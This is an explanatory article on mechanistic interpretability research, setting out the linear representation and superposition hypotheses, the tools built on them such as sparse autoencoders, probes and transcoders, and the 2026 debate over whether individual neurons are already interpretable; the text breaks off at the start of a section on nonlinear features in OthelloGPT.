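# Building research tools on an unconfirmed hypothesis: linear features and superposition in AI interpretability

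## The two hypotheses and the tools that rest on them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying the computation inside it. Nobody designs that computation directly. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs are good, but this doesn't reveal how the network produces them. Researchers want to understand how it does, partly to spot signs of dangerous reasoning in an AI system and to predict how it will behave in untested situations.

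To explain a network, researchers first have to divide it into parts, and every way of dividing it assumes something about how the network stores information. Since 2022, much of the field's tooling has been built on the assumptions that networks represent concepts as directions in a space of numbers (the linear representation hypothesis) and that they represent more concepts than the space has dimensions (superposition). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, concluded that it was still unclear whether superposition is a valid account of networks or merely a useful one.

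So the field has had to choose its tools before knowing whether their assumptions hold. This is legitimate, since researchers also use the tools to test those assumptions, but it means they must rely heavily on research taste, the judgement about which problems and methods deserve effort before the evidence is decisive. In *My research process*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind extends the term to every open-ended decision in a project. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs*, Olah, who helped develop the superposition hypothesis in its current form, links it to picking good problems and good ways of attacking them.

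Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether the hypothesis is true of the network, whether the tool finds what the hypothesis describes, and whether the tool is useful. For example, networks might store everything as directions while the standard tool finds the wrong ones. A tool might reliably catch harmful requests even if the theory behind it is false.

### Activation vectors, features and directions

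A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, whose hidden units are called MLP neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a nonlinear function to it. The simplest such function, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

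The meaning of "feature" is less settled. Broadly, a feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, or a step of the computation, that researchers take a network to represent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularized the two hypotheses in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they considered three definitions of a feature without committing to any. The first counts any function of the input, which is too broad because a mixture of "cat" and "car" would have the same standing as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which is too narrow because a protein-folding model like AlphaFold may represent some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. The third counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with this third definition in mind, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

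A small example shows what it means for a feature to be a direction. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and represents two features, "French" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "about law" along (0.8, −0.6). A sentence with French at strength 2 and law at strength 1 then gives the activation vector

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

We can read back a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. For French this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and for law it gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. These match the original strengths exactly because the two directions are perpendicular.

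The first number rises with both French and law, which are unrelated. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. Yet this layer has two dimensions, which is enough for both features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by rotating a two-neuron code by 45 degrees, which makes both neurons polysemantic without losing any information. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

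How much a single entry of a vector should mean depends on where the vector is in the model. Rotating the whole vector in the residual stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would give an identical model, so there is no reason to expect individual entries there to be special. In the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues argue that this encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it.

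### Linearity, superposition and readable meaning

The linear representation hypothesis generalises the French-and-law layer. It treats an activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

activation vector = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature and w₁ is its direction. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so a feature such as whether a text is in French can still be a complicated function of the text's letters. The main theoretical argument for expecting this format, from Elhage and colleagues, is that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

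The weak form of the hypothesis is that some of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all of them are. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that the strong form is much easier to refute. A single well-established feature with some other shape is enough, and researchers have reported several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because other features could still be directions whatever the counterexample. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how a researcher describes it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but they told "mine" from "yours" with 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to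 name its model, layer, feature and data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) turns the hypothesis into an equation with testable consequences.

Superposition is the further claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by using directions that are not exactly perpendicular. For example, a two-dimensional layer can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0) and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, so all three feature strengths are recovered exactly from two numbers. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, their readings are 0.5 each instead of 1. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel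 to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

The arrangement works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than combinations of them. High-dimensional spaces have room for this because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The width needed depends on how the features are decoded. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features of which at most k are active together. If any decoding procedure is allowed, a width proportional to k·log(m/k) suffices. If each feature has to be readable by a dot product, the width must grow nearly as fast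 as k². In both cases the total number of features can be exponentially large, and the limit is on how many can be active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training, though only on artificial data.

Then there is an assumption that often travels with these two unannounced, that each direction has one meaning which a person could write down.

Neither hypothesis implies that features are readable, and readability does not imply either hypothesis. Every feature could be a direction, and many of those directions could still stand for things like AlphaFold's unnamed chemistry. The days of the week are easily readable but need not lie along one line. Linearity does not imply superposition either, as the French-and-law layer shows. Superposition, as usually defined, is a way of packing directions, so it presupposes the weak form of the linear hypothesis.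 It does not require the strong form, because a layer could hold thousands of overlapping directions alongside features that are not directions.

Published work sometimes conflates the two hypotheses. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of vision models, introduces the linear hypothesis as "also known as the superposition hypothesis" and defines it as requiring directions that are nearly perpendicular and that each match a human-interpretable concept. Under that definition, a direction nobody can interpret would count as evidence against linearity, even though it has no bearing on whether features are linear.

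### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition created a need for a new tool, because older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the activation vector has entries. They could never list the three features in the plane. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues called the family of methods that includes SAEs the most popular way of decomposing a network without labels.

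Training begins with a large sample of activation vectors, x, from one place in the model. An encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds an offset and applies a ReLU:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc).

The result z is the sparse code. It is much longer than x, and nearly all of its entries are zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, gave each 2,304-number activation vector of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B a code with 73,728 entries, of which between 80 and 320 were active on average, depending on the setting. Many researchers call these entries latents, to avoid prejudging whether they are the model's own features. A decoder then adds up one learned direction per active latent:

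x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small, averaged over the sample:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, weighted by λ.

The three directions in the plane show why the second term, the penalty, is needed. The codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both rebuild the vector (2, 0) exactly, because one unit of each direction cancels out. Their reconstruction error is the same, but the penalty is 2λ for the sparser code and 5λ for the other. The penalty also shrinks the code, because a slightly smaller entry lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. With λ = 0.2, the best code for (2, 0) is (1.9, 0, 0) instead of (2, 0, 0). Later designs are meant to remove this shrinkage, and some replace the penalty with a rule that keeps a set number of the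 largest entries.

Each part of this recipe carries a claim about the network:

- The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so it assumes linearity. A curved feature has to appear as many separate latents or end up in the error.
- The dictionary is wider than the layer, which makes sense if there is superposition. The researcher chooses the width, however, and a 16-million-entry dictionary is no evidence of 16 million features.
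- The encoder reads each latent in one step, a weighted sum and a threshold. It assumes that features are accessible to so simple a reader.
- Squared error counts a direction by how much it varies. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary SAE spent 593 latents around one high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token.
- The penalty assumes that few features are active at once, and also that the sparsest description is the network's own. That second part is the more doubtful. An SAE can save an active entry by building "starts with e" into its latent for "elephant", and its general latent for "starts with e" then stays silent on that word.

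The loss doesn't measure meaning, so people or other language models propose a label for each latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. According to Korznikov and colleagues, the whole procedure assumes that a good, sparse reconstruction will match the model's true features. They also found that SAEs with key parts frozen at random values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures, which is a reason not to accept that assumption without further evidence.

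### Which tool needs which assumption

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects texts with and without some property, such as being in French, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation vector. This requires only a single direction along which that property is readable, and the labels specify what the direction represents.

Even so, probe results are limited evidence about the hypotheses. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden quantities into an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. Trained and untrained networks differed only on the reverse test, which measured how much of the activation vector's variation the two quantities accounted for. In networks 1,024 units wide, they accounted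 for 99 per cent after suitable training and around 20 per cent with random weights. A probe's failure is also ambiguous. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one number, with one feature pushing it up and the other pushing it down. No linear probe can explain more than half of either feature's variance, but a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare.

In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the model's activations and watches how its behaviour changes. Anthropic made its Claude 3 Sonnet model write about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up a single SAE latent. Steering requires features to be written along directions, whereas probing requires them to be readable along directions, and Garg and colleagues prove that these requirements are different. Their illustration uses two features, "cat" and "happy". If the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy"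 along (0.6, 0.8), a "cat" probe that ignores "happy" has to be perpendicular to the "happy" direction, as (1, −0.75) is. Steering with that probe vector would add about 1.6 units of "cat" and subtract about 0.9 units of "happy".

Transcoders apply the dictionary idea to computation as well as representation. A transcoder uses sparse latents to imitate what an MLP block does, from its input to its output, rather than to rebuild an activation vector. The direct effect of one active latent on another in a later layer is then the first latent's strength multiplied by a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the transcoders' weights. Chains of these effects make up an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model got from a prompt to an answer. The graphs that Shi and colleagues describe hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so they leave out why the model attended where it did.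 They also include error nodes for whatever the transcoders miss. These nodes make the substitute model built with the transcoders match the original exactly on the given prompt, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is complete.

The most demanding goal is a complete catalogue of a model's features, which an auditor could search for dangerous ones. It needs the strong form of linearity, because the catalogue would omit any feature that is not a direction. People also have to be able to understand every entry, and the method has to find the network's own features without missing any.

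| Tool | Linearity | Superposition | Readable meaning | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One property readable along one direction | Not needed | Comes with the labels | The labels track the property and not something that goes along with it |
| Steering | One property written along one direction | Not needed | Chosen by the researcher | Later layers respond to the added vector |
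| Sparse autoencoder | Most of what the layer represents | Assumed by the wide dictionary | Needed to label the latents | Few features active at once; the sparsest description is the network's own |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | As for the SAE, at both ends of the MLP | Assumed by the wide dictionary | Needed to read the graph | The substitute computes its output in the same way as the original |
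| Complete catalogue | All features (strong form) | Needed if features outnumber dimensions | Needed for every entry | The dictionary matches the network's features and misses none |

The conditions in the lower rows must hold before a researcher can take a result at face value, but a tool can return a result without them. As Shi and colleagues note, an SAE returns a reconstruction whether or not the network satisfies its assumptions, so someone who looks only at the output can't tell when those assumptions fail.

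### How quickly the field came to rely on them

Lee and colleagues used Google Scholar to count the papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They found 612, of which 16 date from 2023 or earlier, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Three date from before 2022 and are about other things, such as how people picture numbers along a line. The count is a rough measure of how much research relies on the hypothesis, because it includes papers that criticize the hypothesis and because interpretability research as a whole was growing in those years.

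Lee and colleagues sorted part of this literature by how the papers use the hypothesis. They listed nearly forty that take it as a methodological assumption, a reason for choosing a probe, a steering vector or an SAE. Eleven others offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples, two test it statistically and one investigates when it holds. If the hypothesis turns out to be false for some layer or feature, the findings in the largest group would still hold as observations about particular models. But those papers would lose their justification for using a linear tool, especially where nobody tried a nonlinear one.

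## The car neuron and the evidence for superposition

The best-known evidence for superposition in a trained network came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into about a thousand classes. Many of its neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. But another responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in the last layer is easy to interpret.

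In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, both then at OpenAI, found a circuit (a group of neurons and the weights connecting them) that seemed to explain such mixtures. One layer contained a car detector. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread into several neurons that mainly detected dogs. In *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), they presented this as a way to store the car signal while freeing a neuron for something else. As long as photographs rarely show both a car and a dog, the dog neurons can carry the car signal without much confusion, and a later neuron can recover "car" from the pattern across them.

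On this reading, the pairing of cars with dogs is arbitrary, because many other pairings would have saved just as much room. Asking why two things share a neuron would therefore teach researchers little, and they would have to unpack a layer before studying it. In October 2026 Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the car circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah showed, and the only one he ever saw. The circuit still became the standard example and helped persuade much of the field to stop studying neurons one by one.

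### Five features in two dimensions

A single circuit in a network that nobody fully understands can be interpreted in more than one way. Elhage and colleagues therefore built small networks whose features they knew in advance and tested whether training would produce superposition. They knew of no earlier work that had shown it unambiguously.

Each input to their model is a list x of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

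h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each direction, and b adds a constant (a bias) to each result. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important.

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by storing the m most important features along perpendicular directions and dropping the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are always active, but it starts to store more than m features as they become sparser.

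The clearest case has five equally important features, two dimensions, and a 5 per cent chance that each feature is active. The trained network arranges the five directions as a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two, and the cosines of these angles are 0.31 and −0.81. If all the directions have length 1 and one feature is active at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves two false readings of 0.31.

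A negative bias can remove those too. If the directions have length 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, the active feature's output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, so the network rebuilds the input exactly. But the bias also distorts weak signals. A feature active at strength 0.5 comes out at 0.28, and one below about 0.31 comes out at 0. The trained networks learned a small negative bias, which leaves some interference but preserves more of the weak signals.

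Whether packing reduces error depends on how often features are active together. If five features are each active 5 per cent of the time, independently, about 77 per cent of inputs have no active feature, 20 per cent have one, and only 2 per cent have two or more. Without a bias, a network that stores two features and drops three has a squared error of 1 whenever a dropped feature is the active one, which averages 0.6 over inputs with one feature active at strength 1. The pentagon's squared error on these inputs is always 2 × 0.31², or 0.19. If all five features are active at strength 1, the pentagon's directions cancel out, every reading is zero, and the squared error is 5, against 3 for the network that drops three features. Sparse data favours the pentagon because such inputs almost never occur.

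Elhage and colleagues found that networks switch between these arrangements abruptly. When they made one of the five features rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the network stopped representing the rare feature. With more dimensions they found triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. They suspected that these were "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The experiment shows that ordinary training produces superposition when there are many sparse features and too few dimensions. But the researchers supplied the sparse features themselves, so it doesn't show whether the text or photographs that a real network learns from break down into features of that kind.

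### Why mixed neurons are not enough

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and said their best validation was whether the toy models' predictions fitted what people had observed about polysemantic neurons. This is a weak test because researchers had built the toy models to explain those neurons, and it is especially weak when other theories explain them too.

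*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways neurons can look mixed in a layer that has more neurons than features. The features may be perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the French-and-law example. The network may represent some features nonlinearly. Or it may have memorised its data much as a lookup table does, in which case there may be no meaningful features to find.

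Training can also produce neurons that mix several jobs when a perfect solution with one job per neuron is available. The same post reports this in small experiments, such as computing the absolute value of each number in a list. The networks learned mixed neurons even when they had far more neurons than they needed and reached zero error, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the mixing.

A neuron may also track a single thing for which the researcher has no concept. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics might see a neuron respond both to rising temperature and to two gases mixing, and call it polysemantic when it tracks entropy. These possibilities don't show that superposition is rare. According to the post, superposition probably causes a substantial share of the mixing in real models, and nobody had yet demonstrated the alternatives in one.

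The inference to superposition can go wrong even in toy networks. One toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which looked like superposition in the computation itself and not only in storage. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's good score to noise in its residual stream, which mixed the inputs together and in effect changed the labels unintentionally. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. Specialists could misread a 50-neuron network with a known task, so a striking example in a large network warrants at least as much suspicion.

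### Cammarata takes back the example

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. His essay, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, withdraws the reading of the car circuit that he helped to publish. That reading holds that the network stores the car feature in dog neurons, which requires a later neuron to recover it. When he returned to the circuit, he found no such neuron. He now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition, and says that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the structure that storage requires. The famous cat-and-car neuron also has an ordinary explanation, according to a Newsroom America report of October 2026, which says it responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

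His retraining experiment is more informative than either reinterpretation. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He counts 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the retrained model's last layer as easily interpretable, whereas almost none were interpretable in the original. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have persisted, because the number of neurons hadn't changed.

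He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller versions would mix more unrelated things. Cammarata reports that they instead had coarser neurons, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each. This is the best evidence in the essay against superposition as an account of InceptionV1. It may not apply to language models. They have to keep track of people, places, grammar and programming languages all at once, so they may need to represent far more things than an image classifier with a thousand classes.

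For language models, he relies on preliminary audits. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A neuron's two poles are the positive and negative signs of its activation. In most current language models, an MLP neuron passes one weighted sum through a smooth variant of the ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The network adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, and the two poles can have different functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,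 Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" when its activation is negative.

Counting by poles is a sensible way to describe what neurons do, but a poor way to settle whether there is superposition. A neuron that represents one feature when its activation is positive and an unrelated feature when it is negative counts as two clean poles. In the toy models, two features at opposite ends of one line are the simplest form of superposition and the first to appear as features become sparser. So some poles that Cammarata counts as clean would be superposition by Elhage and colleagues' definition. How many depends on how often a neuron's two poles represent unrelated features.

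### One job, or several with a story to connect them

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing, then related things, then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and from there to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would look polysemantic to someone who hadn't seen the small steps it took during training.

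This differs from superposition in a way researchers can test. If networks pack features for lack of room, a neuron's new job should be unrelated to its existing ones, since unrelated things seldom appear together and so seldom interfere. If neurons grow by recursive generalization, each new job should be close to one the neuron had at that point in training. Cammarata says this pattern has held everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find when he retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture.

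It is hard to decide what counts as close. The neuron that promotes "John" does so for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two very different functions if classified by its inputs, but only one if classified by its output. People are good at finding links after the fact, and a rater who expects an offshoot will usually be able to suggest one. A fairer test would shuffle the offshoots among neurons and check whether raters who didn't know the true pairings could still match them.

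Cammarata concedes much of this about his own figure. The share of neurons with one job depends on what the rater counts as one thing and how weak an activation the rater still considers. He included a percentage partly because early reviewers felt lost without one. The same choices make it hard to compare his 90 per cent with the much lower results of 2023. That year, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, only 5,203 of them (1.7 per cent) were interpretable, meaning that the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. Better tools and newer models probably explain part of the improvement since then. Part of it must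 come from asking a different question, because an explanation can be right about a neuron's strong activations and still miss most of its overall variation.

### Testing the neurons of a large model

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with measurements, published in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

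They first kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts for each token and set the others to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the network came from the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range.

Superposition also predicts weak activations that barely matter, so this result does not rule it out. In superposition, one active feature makes others appear slightly active, as with the false readings of 0.31 in the pentagon, and the network does better if it ignores them. The result does count against one version of superposition, in which networks spread important features thinly over many neurons, as the car was supposed to be spread over the dog neurons. If that version were right, deleting the weak activations would have destroyed those features. But the average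 loss over ordinary text could rise by only 2.9 per cent even if some rare abilities failed completely.

Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's strong activations into what they call modes. Two activations belong to the same mode if similar earlier neurons cause them and they have similar effects later on. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping activations by their causes and effects improves on judging by eye whether a few example texts seem alike, and it would give the analysis of the two uses of "John" better support. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

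Lastly, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron in plain English, and the researchers tested how much another model could do with it:

- Given a passage, it predicted whether the neuron would fire with 95 per cent accuracy, where the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage that switching off the neuron had caused.
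- It wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure is the least impressive of the three, since a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a random one. The simulation result is harder to dismiss, because the description had to contain enough information to replace the neuron in a working model.

These figures alone don't show that neurons are special. A random direction in the same layer is a blend of all its neurons, and it too will have texts that activate it most and a description that fits them. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random-direction baselines. A neuron's legibility is evidence about how the network is organised only if the neuron is clearly more legible than these baselines. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made a similar comparison in image models and found no difference in interpretability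 between single neurons and random combinations of neurons.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran the deletion test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss, and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That many neurons would make it hard to explain an answer by listing the ones behind it.

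They also noticed that Goodfire's 7.8 per cent leaves out an expert that the model uses for every token. When they included it, about 18 per cent survived Goodfire's rule. When they ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. The group hadn't checked whether this holds for Goodfire's model and gave a reason to doubt that it does. They plan to test Cammarata's 90 per cent with their own labelling study. That test matters more than the deletion results because a layer can be sparse without being readable.

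### What the critics dispute

The essay drew a great deal of attention. MIT Technology Review collected responses from other researchers, and Newsroom America paraphrased them. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

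Potts's complaint was fair in October, but the measurements Goodfire published three weeks later address some of it. Hilton's complaint will hold up longer. It's hard to see how anyone would measure his percentage, but his point doesn't depend on it, because a label for each neuron doesn't explain what hundreds of thousands of them do together. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

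The choice of texts also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that the original purpose of this research was to anticipate surprising behaviour, so descriptions need to hold on inputs unlike the ones that produced them. The post suggests testing them on nonsense text, attempts to break a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that reliably indicates Colorado in encyclopedia articles might do something else in these cases, which matter most to an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour.

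Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability and has a better product if networks are legible as they stand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or a partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes outside checks more valuable, and there were few at the end of November 2026.

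In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears on superposition more directly than a study of what makes neurons fire. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same output vector. If it carried parts of several unrelated features for later layers to separate, that vector should mix their meanings, and it seldom did. Their conclusion depends on the tool they used to put output vectors into words, which might miss meanings it can't express.

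### The residual stream is a different case

Much of the argument so far concerns MLP neurons, and its conclusions may not apply elsewhere in a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not in the MLP neurons. She limits this to networks that are well trained and close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity does not have to compress anything.

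One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be a good use of a network's capacity. She also thinks that the residual stream needs compression much more, and simple arithmetic supports this. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, about 459,000 in total, and all of them write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if even a tenth of those neurons write something distinct, their output directions have to overlap.

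Oddly, then, the more Cammarata succeeds in showing that each neuron has its own function, the stronger the case for superposition in the stream they all write to. This might not follow, because many neurons might write the same thing, or later layers might erase what earlier ones wrote to make room. But Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it seem less likely that layers generally erase and reuse directions.

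Linsefors's remaining reason comes from a method called VPD. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, including Linsefors, developed it mostly at Goodfire and describe it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A sparse autoencoder divides up activation vectors, whereas VPD divides the network's weights into simple subcomponents, only a small fraction of which are needed for any one input. It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. If a layer computed more things than it has neurons, VPD should have found more active subcomponents than neurons. However, VPD would undercount if it merged two small mechanisms into one subcomponent, so the low count may reflect the method rather than the network.

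Direct evidence about interference in the residual stream has come slowly. When feature directions overlap, the weights between layers can appear to connect unrelated features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model. Anthropic's researchers had earlier noticed that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence for it. Turner and colleagues say that until August 2026 they had no trained transformer in which they could point to particular interference weights. They therefore trained a one-layer transformer, broke it down into connections between features, tokens and outputs, and scored each connection by how much it changes the model's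 output and whether the change helps. The approach takes the list of features as given, so it is better suited to examining the effects of superposition than to establishing that the features are the network's own.

### What would count against superposition

The decisive evidence for superposition in MLP neurons would be a working version of the car circuit, in which a feature has no neuron of its own and is spread over neurons whose main functions are unrelated to it, and a later component reads the combination. Researchers could confirm it by removing the combination while leaving each neuron's main function intact, then checking whether the behaviour that depends on the feature fails. If thorough searches of several large language models found no such component, that would count heavily against superposition in MLP neurons. Tigges and colleagues have already traced two circuits in which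 a model separates the different meanings of a neuron, and similar circuits are a sensible place to search. High legibility scores are weaker evidence. They would be stronger if neurons scored clearly higher than random directions, if raters judged how related a neuron's functions were without knowing which belonged together, and if the scores held up for weak activations and for both poles of the same neuron.

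The residual stream needs a different test because it has no natural units to inspect. Superposition would be false of a given layer if later layers used no more features from its residual stream than the stream has dimensions. To count those features, researchers would have to agree on what a feature is and check that removing each one changes the model's output. An easier experiment would copy Cammarata's size comparison by training the same transformer on the same data with progressively wider residual streams. If features overlap because the stream has too few dimensions, unrelated features should overlap less as it widens, and the model should make fewer of the errors that occur when many features are active together. If the overlap stayed the same at every width, superposition would be the wrong explanation for it.

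## Circular, layered and other nonlinear features

The tests for superposition assume that features are directions, so the linear representation hypothesis needs separate tests. One of its best-known successes at first seemed to refute it.

### Black and white, mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips lines of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "A4", with no information about the board or the rules. The network still learned to predict a legal next move 99.99 per cent of the time.

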